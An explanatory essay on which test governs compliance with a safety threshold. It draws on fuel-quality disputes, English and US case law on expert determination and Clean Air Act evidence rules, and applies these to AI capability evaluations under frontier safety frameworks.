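# Governing tests for safety thresholds: which test decides compliance, and when its result can be overturned

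## What is a governing test, and what must it settle in advance?

A governing test is the test that the makers of a contract or rule name in advance to decide whether someone has crossed a threshold. A threshold is a stated limit whose crossing triggers a duty, a penalty or a change of rights. One example is the maximum sulfur content of road diesel. Another is the level of an artificial intelligence (AI) system's skill at, say, planning a biological attack, above which its developer has promised to add safeguards. Two competent testers can measure the same thing and get results on opposite sides of the limit, so someone must decide beforehand which result counts. Oil traders, fuel regulators and food-standards bodies have worked on this problem for decades. People who test AI systems came to it recently and have settled less of it.

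### One cargo, two results

The European diesel standard, EN 590, limits sulfur to 10 milligrams per kilogram of fuel, and DieselNet, a reference site on engine emissions, lists two referee methods for checking it. Under EN ISO 20846, a laboratory burns the fuel and measures the ultraviolet fluorescence of the gas. Under EN ISO 20884, it irradiates the fuel and measures the X-rays that the sulfur atoms emit. Suppose a refiner sells a cargo under a contract whose only quality term is "sulfur, maximum 10 mg/kg", and the buyer may reject anything above that. The refiner's laboratory measures 9.6 mg/kg with the ultraviolet method, and the buyer's laboratory measures 10.5 with the X-ray method. Both laboratories are competent, and a difference of this size is normal between good laboratories.

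Nobody has made a mistake, but the parties still need a yes or no on whether the buyer may reject the cargo. More measurement may not help, since a third laboratory would only add a third number. The two results average 10.05, which is over the limit but passes if rounded to the nearest whole number, and the contract has no rule on averaging or rounding. Copying the EN 590 limit and its list of methods into the contract would not settle which laboratory's result counts, because both methods are on the list.

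### What the parties have to fix

To avoid the quarrel, the refiner and the buyer would have had to agree on eight things: the quantity measured, the method and its version, the sample, the number of runs, the decision rule, who performs the test, when they perform it, and on what grounds the loser can challenge the result. Each omission leads to a different kind of dispute, and English courts have heard several of these kinds.

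The test must specify the quantity being limited, even when it seems obvious. A cargo can differ from the top of a tank to the bottom, so "maximum 10 mg/kg" could mean the average of the whole or the worst litre in it. The UK P&I Club (2017), a shipping insurer, describes such a dispute over the viscosity of a gasoil cargo. The parties had agreed to accept the analysis of a composite sample, which mixes portions of the cargo and so cannot show whether it lies in layers. Their contract had no criteria for deciding whether a layered cargo was acceptable, although the judge observed that they could easily have supplied some.

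Omitting the method produces the dispute in the invented case, and naming one method but using another is hardly better. Steamship Mutual's *Cargo Quality* (2002) recounts *Veba Oil v Petrotrade*, in which the contract set a maximum density of 0.876 kilograms per litre, measured by ASTM D1298. The inspectors used ASTM D4052 instead and got 0.8750. Both sides accepted that D4052 was more accurate and that the cargo would also have passed under D1298. The English Court of Appeal still held that the result did not bind the buyer, because the only reason to specify a method is to have it used.

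Methods also change over time. An American oil contract reproduced by the case-law database vLex called for the "latest edition" of a table for temperature corrections, so a revision between signing and delivery could alter the measured quantity without either party agreeing to it. The eCFR, the official online text of US federal regulations, lists dated versions such as ASTM D2622-16, which make clear which method applies but can become outdated. According to the notes in *EU: Fuels: Diesel and Gasoline*, a page on TransportPolicy.net, European fuel law fixed the methods to the 2004 edition of EN 590 but let member states adopt a replacement at least as accurate and precise. US regulators name one "referee procedure" for each fuel property but let laboratories qualify other procedures against it, according to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller.

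A correctly performed test can still mislead if the sample does not represent the cargo. In the Court of Appeal's *Septo Trading Inc. v Tintrade Ltd* (2021), an inspector analysed a blend of samples from shore tanks and certified a fuel oil at 0.04% sediment, against a limit of 0.1%. After loading, a sample from one of the ships that received the cargo showed 0.37%. The trial judge found that the fuels in the shore tanks were incompatible with one another, so samples taken before they mixed did not represent what went on board. The parties in that case had agreed where to draw the sample. Where parties have not, a buyer with a bad result will contest the sample first. Lloyd's Law Reports' *ExxonMobil Sales and Supply Corporation v. Texaco Limited (The "Helene Knutsen")* (2003) concerns a diesel cargo that the buyers rejected even though it had passed inspection at the loading port. The argument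 in court was partly about whether the contract contained a term about the samples the inspector tested.

The number of runs matters because results vary from run to run. Suppose the diesel contains exactly 10 mg/kg and a single run is equally likely to read above or below that figure. A refiner who runs the test five times and reports the lowest value will have a passing result 31 times in 32, and a buyer who reports the highest will have a failing one just as often. The US Environmental Protection Agency guards against this when a laboratory seeks to qualify a sulfur method by asking for 20 results, in sequence and with "no omissions" (EPA, 2020).

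A decision rule turns a measured result, with its uncertainty, into "complies" or "does not comply". Without one, the refiner will argue that a reading of 10.5 does not prove the true value is above 10, and the buyer will reply that a reading of 9.6 does not prove it is below 10. Both arguments are sound. A rule might accept any single reading up to the limit, or it might require a guard band, which is a margin below the limit that allows for measurement error.

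The parties must also choose who runs the test. In the invented case, each side trusts its own laboratory. Commercial parties usually solve this by jointly appointing and paying an inspector. They can also choose expert determination, a contractual procedure in which a named expert, rather than a court or arbitrator, makes a binding decision on a technical question. Haynes Boone's *You do the maths* (2026), a law firm's commentary on a dispute over the stadium of West Ham United football club, criticises a clause that left the parties to agree later what expertise their expert should have. Because people in dispute cooperate badly, the firm recommends that the contract itself specify the expertise and who nominates the expert if the parties cannot agree.

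Two conflicting test results can both be correct if they come from different times. The diesel might contain 9.6 mg/kg at the loading port and 10.5 on arrival because it picked up residue from a ship's pipes. CMS Law-Now (2017) reports on a gasoil contract under which an inspector determined quality at the moment of loading onto the first ship, so the test did not cover any later deterioration. The result was final except for fraud or manifest error, which roughly means a mistake too obvious for reasonable people to disagree about. The purchaser had five days to challenge the result.

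If an agreement doesn't say when an expert's decision can be challenged, the law may supply the grounds. Under English common law, according to Haynes Boone, the decision is binding even if it is wrong, unless it resulted from fraud or the expert materially departed from instructions, for example by answering the wrong question. A party that wants protection against obvious mistakes has to write it into the agreement.

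### What weight the result carries

Suppose the refiner and the buyer had settled all of this and named the ultraviolet method, so the governing test result is 9.6. The buyer still has a report of 10.5, and how the buyer can use it depends on the legal effect that the contract or the law gives the named test.

If the result is conclusive, the cargo counts as compliant, and the second report is irrelevant unless it helps to establish one of the agreed grounds for challenge. In *Septo*, the trial judge accepted that the fuel was outside the specification and awarded the buyer damages of $3,058,801, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision because the parties had made the inspector's certificate binding. Lord Justice Males held that "final", "binding" and "conclusive" all meant the same thing in that setting.

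A rebuttable presumption is weaker, because the law draws a conclusion from the test result but lets the other side prove the opposite. The buyer would have to show that the sulfur content was above 10 mg/kg, and a single reading of 10.5, within the normal scatter between laboratories, would probably not be enough. EPA's approach to gasoline sulfur is somewhat similar. EPA's *Can a refiner or importer use gasoline sulfur test methods* describes ASTM D2622 as the benchmark for determining compliance, but allows a company raising an affirmative defence to rely on other methods under certain conditions.

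The parties may also treat the result as one piece of evidence among others. A court would then weigh 9.6 and 10.5 alongside the parties' other evidence, and with readings so close, the outcome might depend on who bears the burden of proof. Lord Justice Males called it perfectly reasonable for parties to choose a certificate that is "merely evidence". In *Septo*, however, the parties appeared to have chosen both a binding certificate and one that was only evidence. Their own email made the certificate binding, while the printed standard terms they had incorporated made it binding "for invoicing purposes" and preserved the buyer's right to bring a quality claim. He concluded that, for quality, the printed words had the same effect as making the certificate not binding, and that the email prevailed. A clause can therefore name the tester, the sample and the method, and the parties may still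 have to litigate whether the result is binding.

### Whether there is a fact behind the test

A further question, which the word "binding" tends to hide, is whether a test measures something that exists independently of it. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, separates methods partly on this ground in its *Guidance on Process for Submission, Consideration and Endorsement of Methods*. A "defining" method yields a value that "can only be arrived at in terms of the method per se". One example is loss on drying, the weight a sample loses when dried in the prescribed way. More heat or more time changes the figure, and there is no true loss on drying that either figure approximates. Codex therefore lists no reference or approved alternative method alongside a defining one.

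Chloride is different because a food contains a certain amount of it, whoever measures it. For such quantities, Codex can approve several methods, expects them to give the same result on compliance, and designates one as the reference method for disputes. A test result is evidence of the actual amount and can be wrong. European fuel limits work the same way. The notes in *EU: Fuels: Diesel and Gasoline* describe them as "true values", which an individual measurement only estimates.

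The role a test has depends to a surprising degree on regulators' choices rather than on chemistry. An older US fuel rule, also in J. J. Keller's collection, has a category of "method-defined" parameters, for which the prescribed test "defines the regulatory standard". Vapour pressure and distillation figures fit this category because they depend on how the fuel is heated or confined. But the category also includes the benzene content of gasoline, even though a chemist would say that gasoline contains a definite quantity of benzene. The current rules treat sulfur, by contrast, as an "absolute" parameter, for which a method's accuracy can be evaluated.

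Private parties can make the same choice. In Lord Justice Males's analysis of *Septo*, the certificate clause required the seller only to supply fuel that the inspector had certified as meeting the specification, whether or not it actually did.

A conclusive test and a defining test can thus produce the same verdict, but a contrary result from a second method means something different in each case. If the test defines the limit, the second method measures something else, so its result does not contradict the first. If the test is conclusive evidence of a fact, the second method may well be right, but the parties have agreed to accept the error. The accuracy of D4052 in *Veba* was worth discussing only because gasoil has a true density. The court's point was that the parties had not agreed to be bound by the most accurate available estimate of that density.

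### The same questions for AI systems

Four terms recur in setting AI safety thresholds. A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, usually a scored set of tasks, such as virology questions or exercises in breaking into a computer network. Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out the system's best performance through better prompts, tools, further training or more attempts. The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the software around the AI model that controls the model's tools, memory and number of attempts during the test. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties capability thresholds to required safeguards. If an evaluation shows that a model has a dangerous capability named in the policy, the developer must protect or restrict the model as the policy specifies.

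All eight elements of a governing test have counterparts here, but some, such as the quantity being measured, are harder to define than they are for diesel. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, describes the target of an evaluation as a "measurement construct", an abstract concept that nobody can measure directly. The system under test also has to be defined. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates a system's identity, including its name, version and any further training, from its operating context, including its tools, settings and computing budget. A score applies to the combination of the two. The Network adds that two companies can serve nominally the same model with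 materially different capabilities.

Repeated runs present the refiner's temptation again, though testers regard this form of it as legitimate. Under a scoring rule called pass@k, a model gets credit for a task if any of *k* attempts succeeds. A model that solves a task on one attempt in five will, if the attempts are independent, solve it at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time. Which figure is relevant depends on whether the feared misuse allows ten tries, but a threshold of "50% of tasks solved" means little unless it specifies *k*. Sampling also has a counterpart in model testing, which is that testers should tune their prompts on one set of tasks and report scores only from another. The Network ranks failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

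A model's score may rise with better elicitation, such as better prompts or a better harness, whereas the amount of sulfur in diesel doesn't depend on how hard the analyst tries. A high score, if genuine, shows that the model has the capability, but a low score may reflect either a weak model or poor elicitation. OpenAI's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. A capability evaluation is therefore supposed to be evidence of a fact, like a density reading, but its result depends on the procedure, as the result for loss on drying does. If a framework doesn't specify the procedure, a developer and an outside tester can both report honest scores and still disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

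Common practice does not yet fill such gaps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) found no widely used standard even for documenting evaluations of dangerous capabilities. It proposed a checklist that includes the exact model version, the number of runs and the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern. In 2026 the US standards institute NIST invited comments on draft guidance and wrote, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The Network's guidance of July 2026 covers versions, trials and scoring in detail, but its scope excludes the interpretation of results, which includes the decision rule.

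## When is a test result binding under a contract?

Under English law, a test result binds the parties to a contract only because they agreed to accept it. An accurate method and a skilled tester are not enough to make it binding. A buyer with a contrary result therefore has to show either that the agreement did not cover what the tester did or that it allowed this kind of challenge.

Contracts usually make a test result binding through expert determination. Haynes Boone's list of typical subjects includes whether goods meet a specification, royalty calculations, property valuations and price adjustments in energy contracts. In 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to a similar arrangement, in which an expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence. Unlike an arbitrator, an expert need not hold a hearing and may rely on personal knowledge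 or a laboratory rather than on the parties' evidence. The English arbitration statute does not apply to expert determination, so the expert's powers and the grounds for challenging the decision come almost entirely from the contract.

Oil traders commonly agree that an independent inspector's findings will be "final and binding for both parties save fraud or manifest error". *The use of final and binding determination clauses in international trade contracts*, in Lloyd's Shipping & Trade Law, observes that negotiators readily accept the phrase, and that many people try to overturn the inspector's finding once something goes wrong. Litigants have mostly disputed what makes an error manifest. They have also disputed whether the expert did what the parties asked for, a ground of challenge that the phrase does not mention.

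### Agreeing to accept mistakes

Under older English cases such as *Dean v Prince*, a court could set aside an expert's determination if a mistake had affected the result. English courts became less willing to do so with *Campbell v Edwards*, reported in 1976. A landlord and a tenant had agreed that a surveyor would set the price for the surrender of a lease, and the landlord later obtained much lower valuations from other surveyors. The Court of Appeal held the landlord to the original price. Lord Denning reasoned that people who agree to be bound by an expert's decision are bound even if the expert makes a mistake.

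In *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services* (1992), the parties to a share sale had appointed accountants to settle a disagreement, with final and binding effect. Lord Justice Dillon asked what question the parties had referred to the accountants and whether the accountants had answered it. If they had, the court would not check the answer. He contrasted this with *Jones v Jones*, in which a valuer was told to hire a specialist to value some machinery but valued it himself. Hunton's *Manifest Error in Expert Determinations*, a law firm's guide for the oil and gas sector, cites *Campbell* and *Jones v Sherwood* for the modern rule that a mistake alone does not undo a determination.

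The parties give up the chance to correct a wrong result so that they can get a result quickly, which matters a good deal when a loaded ship is waiting at a berth.

### The more accurate test in *Veba*

*Veba Oil Supply and Trading Gmbh v Petrotrade Inc* (2001), the dispute over gasoil density mentioned earlier, shows when that bargain no longer applies. The sellers had supplied 25,000 tonnes of gasoil at Antwerp. One clause of the contract listed the density limit, 0.876 kilograms per litre, with the test method, ASTM D1298. Another required an independent inspector to determine quality "in the manner customary" at the loading installation, and made that determination final and binding except in cases of fraud or manifest error.

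Steamship Mutual notes that a representative of the buyers watched the inspectors use ASTM D4052 instead to get their result of 0.8750. The buyers had resold the gasoil to the Lebanese oil ministry on similar terms. According to Bingham, a columnist for the trade magazine *Building*, the cargo failed a D1298 test when it arrived. The buyers claimed damages, and the sellers asked the court to dismiss the claim without a trial, arguing that the Antwerp result was final.

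The sellers had a strong case on the facts. Both sides accepted that the samples would have passed under either method, that inspectors at Antwerp customarily used D4052, and that D4052 was more accurate. Bingham puts the difference in accuracy at a factor of ten. The sellers argued that the specification clause only set a limit, which anyone could check by any sound method, and that the inspectors had worked in the customary manner, as the contract required.

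The trial judge and the Court of Appeal both rejected these arguments. The words about local custom covered only the parts of the procedure that the parties had not specified elsewhere, and they had specified the density method. The agreed fact that D1298 would have given a pass did not help, because the parties had agreed to accept the result of an actual D1298 test, and nobody had performed one at Antwerp.

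The buyers had won the right to a trial, at which the D4052 reading would no longer be conclusive. To win damages, they would still have had to prove that the gasoil was too dense when they bought it, and the sellers could have used the reading as evidence against them.

Lord Justice Simon Brown distinguished mistakes from departures from instructions, in reasoning that Mr Justice Cresswell later quoted at length in *AIC Ltd v Its Testing Services (UK) Ltd* (2005). When an expert makes a mistake "in the course of carrying out his instructions", the result still binds the parties unless their contract says otherwise, because they took that risk. They never agreed to accept a result from an expert who departed from the instructions. An inspector who used D1298 and misread the instrument would have made a mistake, and the result could still have bound the parties. Using D4052 was a departure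 from instructions, so the result did not bind them, however well the inspector performed the test.

Bingham thought that almost anyone in commerce would find this laughable, but he also gave the practical argument for it. Courts can seldom be confident that a departure from the agreed method made no difference, and they do not like to guess. If judges excused every substitution that looked like an improvement, the parties would call rival chemists to argue about methods, which they had appointed an inspector to avoid. This argument is weak in *Veba* itself, because the parties had already agreed on what D1298 would have shown, so the court had nothing to guess about. The result makes sense only if the parties are entitled to the agreed method whether or not it would have changed the outcome.

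### How small a departure counts?

The judges in *Veba* agreed on the outcome but not on how to identify a departure serious enough to undo a determination. Lord Justice Simon Brown, with whom Lord Justice Tuckey agreed, would count every departure unless it is trivial, meaning that it obviously "could make no possible difference to either party". Lord Justice Dyson would have asked whether the parties would reasonably have regarded the departure as sufficient to invalidate the determination. His test leaves more room for common sense, but the parties would have more to litigate because they will seldom have discussed the matter beforehand.

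*Shell UK Ltd et al v Enterprise Oil plc* (1999) shows that a small departure from the agreed procedure may be enough to stop an expert's result from binding the parties. The expert used software that was almost equivalent to what the parties had specified, and the court treated this as a material departure. The two programs could still have differed, even though an engineer might reasonably have seen no practical difference between them.

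A dispute over gasoline shipped on the *Kriti Palm* raises harder questions. In 1996 Mobil sold the gasoline to a trading company, AIC, at the Coryton refinery in England. Its vapour pressure, which indicates how readily the fuel evaporates, was not to exceed 9.0 pounds per square inch (psi) as measured by ASTM D5191. The inspection company, ITS, measured it by ASTM D323 and certified that the fuel met the specification. As with the density method in *Veba*, the parties had not asked for D323. But the two vapour-pressure methods should give comparable results when laboratories perform them correctly, and Cresswell accepted expert evidence that ITS had not followed the D323 procedure either. Careless execution, more than the choice of method, probably made the readings too low.

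Simon Brown's distinction between mistakes and departures from instructions has an odd result here. Using D323 was the clear departure, even though it may have done little harm. If the technician had used D5191 just as carelessly, the certificate would have been equally wrong, but Mobil could have called the error a mistake and held AIC to the result. AIC might have replied that someone who skips steps in D5191 has not performed D5191. A court that accepted this reply for every missed step would turn most laboratory errors into departures and leave few certificates final, but one that never accepted it would let an inspector bind the parties with a test that was D5191 in name only. The difference between a mistake and a departure is "obvious", as Simon Brown said, when the tester uses a different method altogether, but his summary gives no rule for the steps within a method.

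ITS also used a British method, IP 154, instead of ASTM D130 for copper corrosion, and made similar substitutions for distillation and oxidation stability. One expert witness regarded the methods in each pair as technically equivalent and expected no significant difference between their results. The substitutions might therefore be trivial under Simon Brown's test, but a party relying on *Shell* could argue that "no significant difference" still allows for some difference. Parties who would accept either of two equivalent methods can avoid this argument by naming both in the contract.

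### When a later test disagrees

A buyer more often has a contrary test result than proof that the inspector used the wrong method. *Galaxy Energy International Ltd (BVI) v Eurobunker SpA*, in Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter, concerns a 2001 dispute of this kind over 9,000 to 10,000 tons of low-sulphur fuel oil. The contract made an independent surveyor's results final and binding except for manifest error. The test results differed, and the parties disagreed about whether there had been such an error.

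A disparity alone will rarely establish manifest error, which the Court of Appeal defined in *Veba* a few months later as "oversights and blunders" too obvious to admit of any difference of opinion. Competent laboratories normally differ within a margin known as reproducibility, so a contrary reading does not show which of them is wrong. A very large gap is better evidence that something went wrong, but the fault might lie with either laboratory or with the sample. The more investigation it takes to find the fault, the harder it is to call the error manifest. In *Septo*, the Court of Appeal upheld a binding fuel-oil certificate against the buyer even though the later sediment reading was about nine times the certified one.

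In the *Kriti Palm* litigation, ITS had certified a blend of samples from the shore tanks at 8.22 psi. AIC resold the cargo to an American buyer under a contract that left quality to the same inspection at the loading port. When the ship reached New York in April 1996, ITS's American affiliate tested samples from the ship's tanks by D5191 and got 9.11 to 9.56 psi. Another inspection company, SGS, got 9.30 to 9.69 psi. After these tests, the American buyer refused the regular gasoline and demanded a discount of $230,000.

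ITS staff in England then retested what was left of the original samples without telling AIC or Mobil, using the type of machine that D5191 calls for. The results for gasoline from the four shore-tank loadings were mixed:

| Shore-tank loading | Certificate, by D323 (psi) | Retest (psi) |
|---|---|---|
| Tank 75x1, first parcel | about 8.9 | 9.30 and 9.39 |
| Tank 75x1, second parcel | about 7.7 | 8.47 and 8.69 |
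| Tank 100x1 | about 7.8 | 9.43 and 9.46 |
| Tank 61x4 | 8.85 and 9.01 | 8.67 and 8.66 |

Gasoline in an opened bottle loses its lightest components, which lowers its vapour pressure, so the original samples' vapour pressure was probably even higher. Cresswell found that the regular gasoline had probably been outside the specification before it left the shore tanks.

The day after the retests, an ITS representative told AIC by telephone that "we will be standing by that certificate" but did not mention the retests. AIC's bank paid Mobil the next day. AIC then insisted that the certificate bound the American buyer and sued in Switzerland. It won at first but lost on appeal in 2002, and the Geneva appeal court ordered it to pay the buyer $1,165,037 plus interest and costs.

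AIC knew about the wrong method, D323, before it paid, and could have argued in 1996 that its use released AIC from the certificate. Cresswell thought it understandable that AIC, which had little experience of gasoline, could not tell whether the departure from the correct method was trivial and asked the inspectors instead. Because of their answer, AIC paid in full and then demanded full payment from its own buyer.

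AIC eventually sued the inspectors. Counsel for ITS argued that an inspector, like an arbitrator, has finished its task once it gives its decision, and has no duty to speak if it later changes its opinion. Cresswell rejected the comparison. The laboratory's accreditation standard required it to notify clients promptly in writing of anything that cast doubt on a certificate, and to make material corrections in a supplement. He held that ITS owed Mobil and AIC a similar duty as part of its obligation to take reasonable care. A tester is therefore not entitled to keep quiet about an error just because a clause makes its certificate final between buyer and seller.

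Cresswell also found ITS liable for deceit. The Court of Appeal overturned that finding in 2006, in *AIC Ltd v ITS Testing Services (UK) Ltd (‘the Kriti Palm’)*, but held that AIC had proved deliberate concealment. The concealment mattered because ITS had argued that AIC sued too late, and English law extends the time limit when a defendant deliberately conceals a relevant fact.

### How obvious must an error be?

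The leading recent decision on manifest error came from a dispute over West Ham United's stadium. *VAR*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, sets out the history. In 2013 a public body called E20 granted the club's owner a 99-year concession to play there. E20 would receive a payment if the club's main shareholders later sold shares and the proceeds, after certain adjustments, reached £125 million. In 2021 an investor bought 187 shares from them for more than £25.8 million and paid £18 million for an option to buy another 1,022. Both sides agreed that the share purchase entitled E20 to about £2.5 million. E20 claimed a further £3.6 million on the option fee, and the expert appointed by both sides agreed. The contract made the expert's determination final and binding "in the absence of manifest error".

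The club's owner went to the High Court and won in January 2025. The contract defined the relevant proceeds in several sub-clauses separated by the word "or", and the deputy judge, Paul Mitchell KC, read them as alternatives. He thought the expert was wrong to combine two of them and to treat the share purchase and the option as one transaction. According to Building Law Monthly's *Expert determination and "manifest error"*, he held that an error need not be a "blunder" or a "howler" if it is obvious enough to leave no room for disagreement. Adams, of the law firm Gowling WLG, reports that the judge saw the task as "applying the words of the Agreement and doing the mathematics". *Victory for West Ham*, by Hobbs and Howell, reports that he ordered E20 to repay the £3.6 million.

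In February 2026 the Court of Appeal unanimously restored the expert's determination. Lord Justice Phillips accepted that the club's reading had force and that a court interpreting the contract itself might adopt it. But an error is manifest only if a brief investigation shows it to be so obvious that nobody could reasonably disagree. The contract's definition of a transaction was wide enough to include a sale of shares together with an option, and "or" could separate rules for different parts of one deal. The expert could also consider the clause's purpose, which was to let E20 share in what the shareholders received. His reading was arguable, so it was binding even if it was wrong.

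The club's owner had also argued that a formula is different from other contract terms. Parties who agree on a formula expect the expert to apply it correctly, so an expert who misreads it has not followed instructions. Hunton reports that the owner's counsel accepted that, on this argument, a party that failed to show a manifest error in reading a formula could relabel the same complaint as a departure from instructions. The court answered that the parties had instructed the expert to decide their dispute about the formula without making a manifest error, and that he had done so.

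The same argument does not work for the inspectors in *Veba*, even though they could arguably have read the words about local custom as permission to use D4052. This is probably because the parties had asked them to measure a density, not to decide which method the contract required. The stadium expert, by contrast, had to interpret the contract because the parties disagreed about its meaning. A tester therefore gets the benefit of the doubt on questions the parties referred to the tester, but a court decides for itself what those questions were.

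Soon afterwards the Commercial Court, part of the High Court, did find a manifest error, in *Nawaz-Khan v UAP*. According to Adams, the dispute arose from the sale of a group of companies. The price formula added the amounts "held" by the company for possible negligence claims and for deferred fee income. The company had not set aside any such funds, and its accounts only recorded liabilities of £350,000 and £158,622. The expert reasoned that accountants use "held" for such balances and added both figures to the price, so the buyers would have paid more because the company owed more. The court called this "arithmetically incorrect" and "manifestly inappropriate" and deducted both sums.

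The court in *Nawaz-Khan* did not refer to the West Ham appeal, but Adams regards the two decisions as consistent. Both experts gave reasons for their reading of a formula, but the West Ham expert's reading fitted the purpose of the clause, whereas the reading in *Nawaz-Khan* made a buyer pay for debts as if they were assets. The court in *Nawaz-Khan* also agreed that misreading a formula did not take an expert outside his authority. Still, a judge has to decide whether others could reasonably disagree with a conclusion the judge may find plain, and judges will not always agree on that. In the West Ham case, the deputy judge thought the expert's error was obvious, but three appeal judges thought there might be no error.

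A final determination also settles only the question the parties referred to the expert. In *Nawaz-Khan*, the buyers objected that the sellers had prepared the closing accounts with an income policy that breached a British accounting standard. The expert decided that the contract required only consistency with earlier accounts, and the court let his decision stand. But the sellers had separately promised that the earlier accounts complied with the standard, and the buyers recovered £12,862.50 for breach of that promise.

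### How American rules differ

American sales law also makes the binding force of a test depend on agreement. Section 2-515 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, lets either party to a dispute inspect, test and sample the goods, even if the other party has them. The results are ordinary evidence, but the parties may agree to have a third party inspect the goods and to be bound by its findings in later litigation. Under the code's official comment, they can leave as much or as little to the third party as they like, from the physical condition of the goods to whether the goods conform, including what the contract means.

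Delaware's courts, which hear many disputes over company sales, start from a narrower view of what an expert may decide. In *Penton Business Media Holdings v Informa* (2018), the Court of Chancery distinguished arbitrators, who can rule on legal claims, from experts, who normally decide a specific factual question within their field. The Delaware Supreme Court endorsed the distinction in *Terrell v Kiromic Biopharma* (2023). Parties can give an expert wider authority, but courts do not readily assume that they have. A judge taking this approach would have been more likely to decide whether West Ham's share sale and option were one transaction, rather than leave that question to the expert. A laboratory appointed as an expert would decide the sulfur content, but probably not whether the contract allowed rounding.

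When the US government buys goods, it is bound by accepting them rather than by a test result. The standard inspection clause for fixed-price supplies in the Federal Acquisition Regulation makes acceptance conclusive except in cases of latent defects, fraud or "gross mistakes amounting to fraud", or where the contract provides otherwise. A gross mistake amounting to fraud is an error serious enough to mislead the government into accepting the goods, and the government does not have to prove that the contractor intended to deceive it. If the government tests a product, passes it and then finds a defect before accepting it, the contractor is still responsible.

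The English formula has no equivalent of the exception for latent defects, which exist at acceptance but which a reasonable inspection could not discover. Under that exception, a later test can count even when the earlier one was free of error. If the contract in *Septo* had included it, the buyer could have argued that samples from separate shore tanks could not reveal sediment that formed only when the fuels mixed. The seller would have replied that a sample from the loaded ship would have revealed the sediment, so a reasonable inspection could have found the defect.

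## If a regulation names a test method, can other evidence prove a violation?

Under the US Clean Air Act, other evidence can prove a violation, provided it helps show what the named test would have found. Congress, the courts and EPA took more than 20 years to reach that answer and have left some of its consequences unresolved.

In a contract, the named test decides compliance because the buyer and seller agreed to it. That reasoning doesn't extend to regulations, because neither factory owners nor the people who live downwind choose the test. Regulators name a test so that everyone knows what a limit means. But if only that test can prove a violation, a factory can exceed the limit without penalty whenever nobody is running the test.

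If only a reference test could prove an air pollution violation, regulators would be unable to prove one for nearly all of the time a plant operates. EPA's *Credible Evidence Revisions* (1997), the notice in which the agency changed its rules on proof, cites a 1990 government audit which found that large plants typically had a reference test once every five years. A test could cost up to $100,000 and take a week or more. The plant's own staff usually scheduled and ran it, so they could tune the equipment beforehand. Inspectors also visited about once a year, but Pennsylvania officials estimated that continuous monitoring might be 50 times more likely than these visits to reveal a violation.

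### Why courts tied limits to their tests

The case for keeping to the named test goes back to *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), in which cement makers challenged EPA's emission limits. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, noticed that EPA had used one technique to work out what limit plants could meet and had prescribed another for checking compliance. It required EPA to explain the difference. Suppose EPA surveys well-run plants with a filter that catches only solid dust, finds that they emit 30 units, and sets the limit at 35. If inspectors then use equipment that also collects condensing vapour, they might measure 40 units at the same plants. The plants would be violating a limit that EPA had meant them to meet, even though their emissions had not changed.

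The court also doubted whether inspectors could judge smoke accurately by eye, and told EPA to find out whether it could measure compliance with "reasonable accuracy". EPA later argued that neither point makes a reference method the only permissible proof. That seems right, because the court was reviewing how EPA had set a limit, not how it might prove a violation. Still, the case gave companies a basis for arguing that a limit can't be separated from its test.

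Method 9, the inspectors' procedure for judging smoke by eye, led to further disputes. One was *Donner Hanna Coke Corp. v. Costle* (1979). EPA had modified the method to test coke ovens, which did not emit smoke continuously, without going through rulemaking, the public procedure for making regulations. The company faced possible criminal prosecution based on the results. This account comes from *Test Methods Matter*, a 2010 article by Howard, Guerrero and Ohta, three lawyers who had defended a utility against EPA's use of another unofficial method.

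A federal court in California took the strictest position on this question in *United States v. Kaiser Steel* (1984). EPA had sued over smoke from a steel plant and offered expert testimony about days on which nobody had performed Method 9. The court refused to consider the testimony because it read EPA's own regulations as making Method 9 the only admissible proof. EPA could therefore establish violations only for days on which an observer had performed the test. According to Howard and colleagues, EPA complained that thousands of well-documented violations would go unpunished.

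### How Congress and EPA responded

*Kaiser Steel* interpreted EPA's regulations, not the Clean Air Act, which lets EPA bring a case based on "any information available" to it. Congress passed an amendment to the Act in 1990, but its wording left room for argument. The amendment requires courts, when setting a penalty, to consider how long the violation lasted, "as established by any credible evidence (including evidence other than the applicable test method)".

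Read on their own, those words concern only how long a violation lasted. A company could still insist that EPA use the reference method to prove that a violation had occurred at all, and Senator Chafee described the provision in roughly that way when the bill was introduced. The Senate's report on the bill went much further. It said that courts could consider any evidence admissible under the ordinary rules, such as data from continuous monitors, and that the amendment overruled *Kaiser Steel* to the extent that the court had excluded such evidence. EPA relied on the report and on its older power to act on any information. Howard and colleagues rely on the narrower text of the statute and consider EPA's position incoherent. They ask why the agency spent four years making a rule to confirm a power it claimed it had always had.

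A federal court in Colorado accepted the broader reading in 1995, before EPA had finished its rule. An environmental group had used data from a coal plant's monitors to allege more than 19,000 violations over five years. The plant had to undergo a Method 9 test only every six months, and the group had no right to enter the site and perform one. The court reasoned that citizens could hardly enforce the law, as Congress had intended, if they needed evidence that only the plant could collect.

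EPA issued its credible evidence rule in February 1997, adding nearly identical wording to five sections of its regulations. One of them, section 52.12(c), appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Source surveillance* (1972) and covers federal enforcement of the states' air-quality plans. Under that section, the test method named in a state's plan "shall be used", and if the plan names none, inspectors generally use EPA's. But to establish whether someone has violated the plan, a party may use "any credible evidence or information", even on its own, as long as it is relevant to whether the plant "would have been in compliance" if someone had performed the appropriate test.

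Because of that last condition, the named test still defines the limit. EPA can win a case without a Method 9 reading, but it has to show what Method 9 would probably have found. In its standards for new plants, the agency first proposed saying that performance tests "may" determine compliance, but it went back to "shall" to make clear that the tests remained the benchmark. A company can also use other evidence to show that it would have passed.

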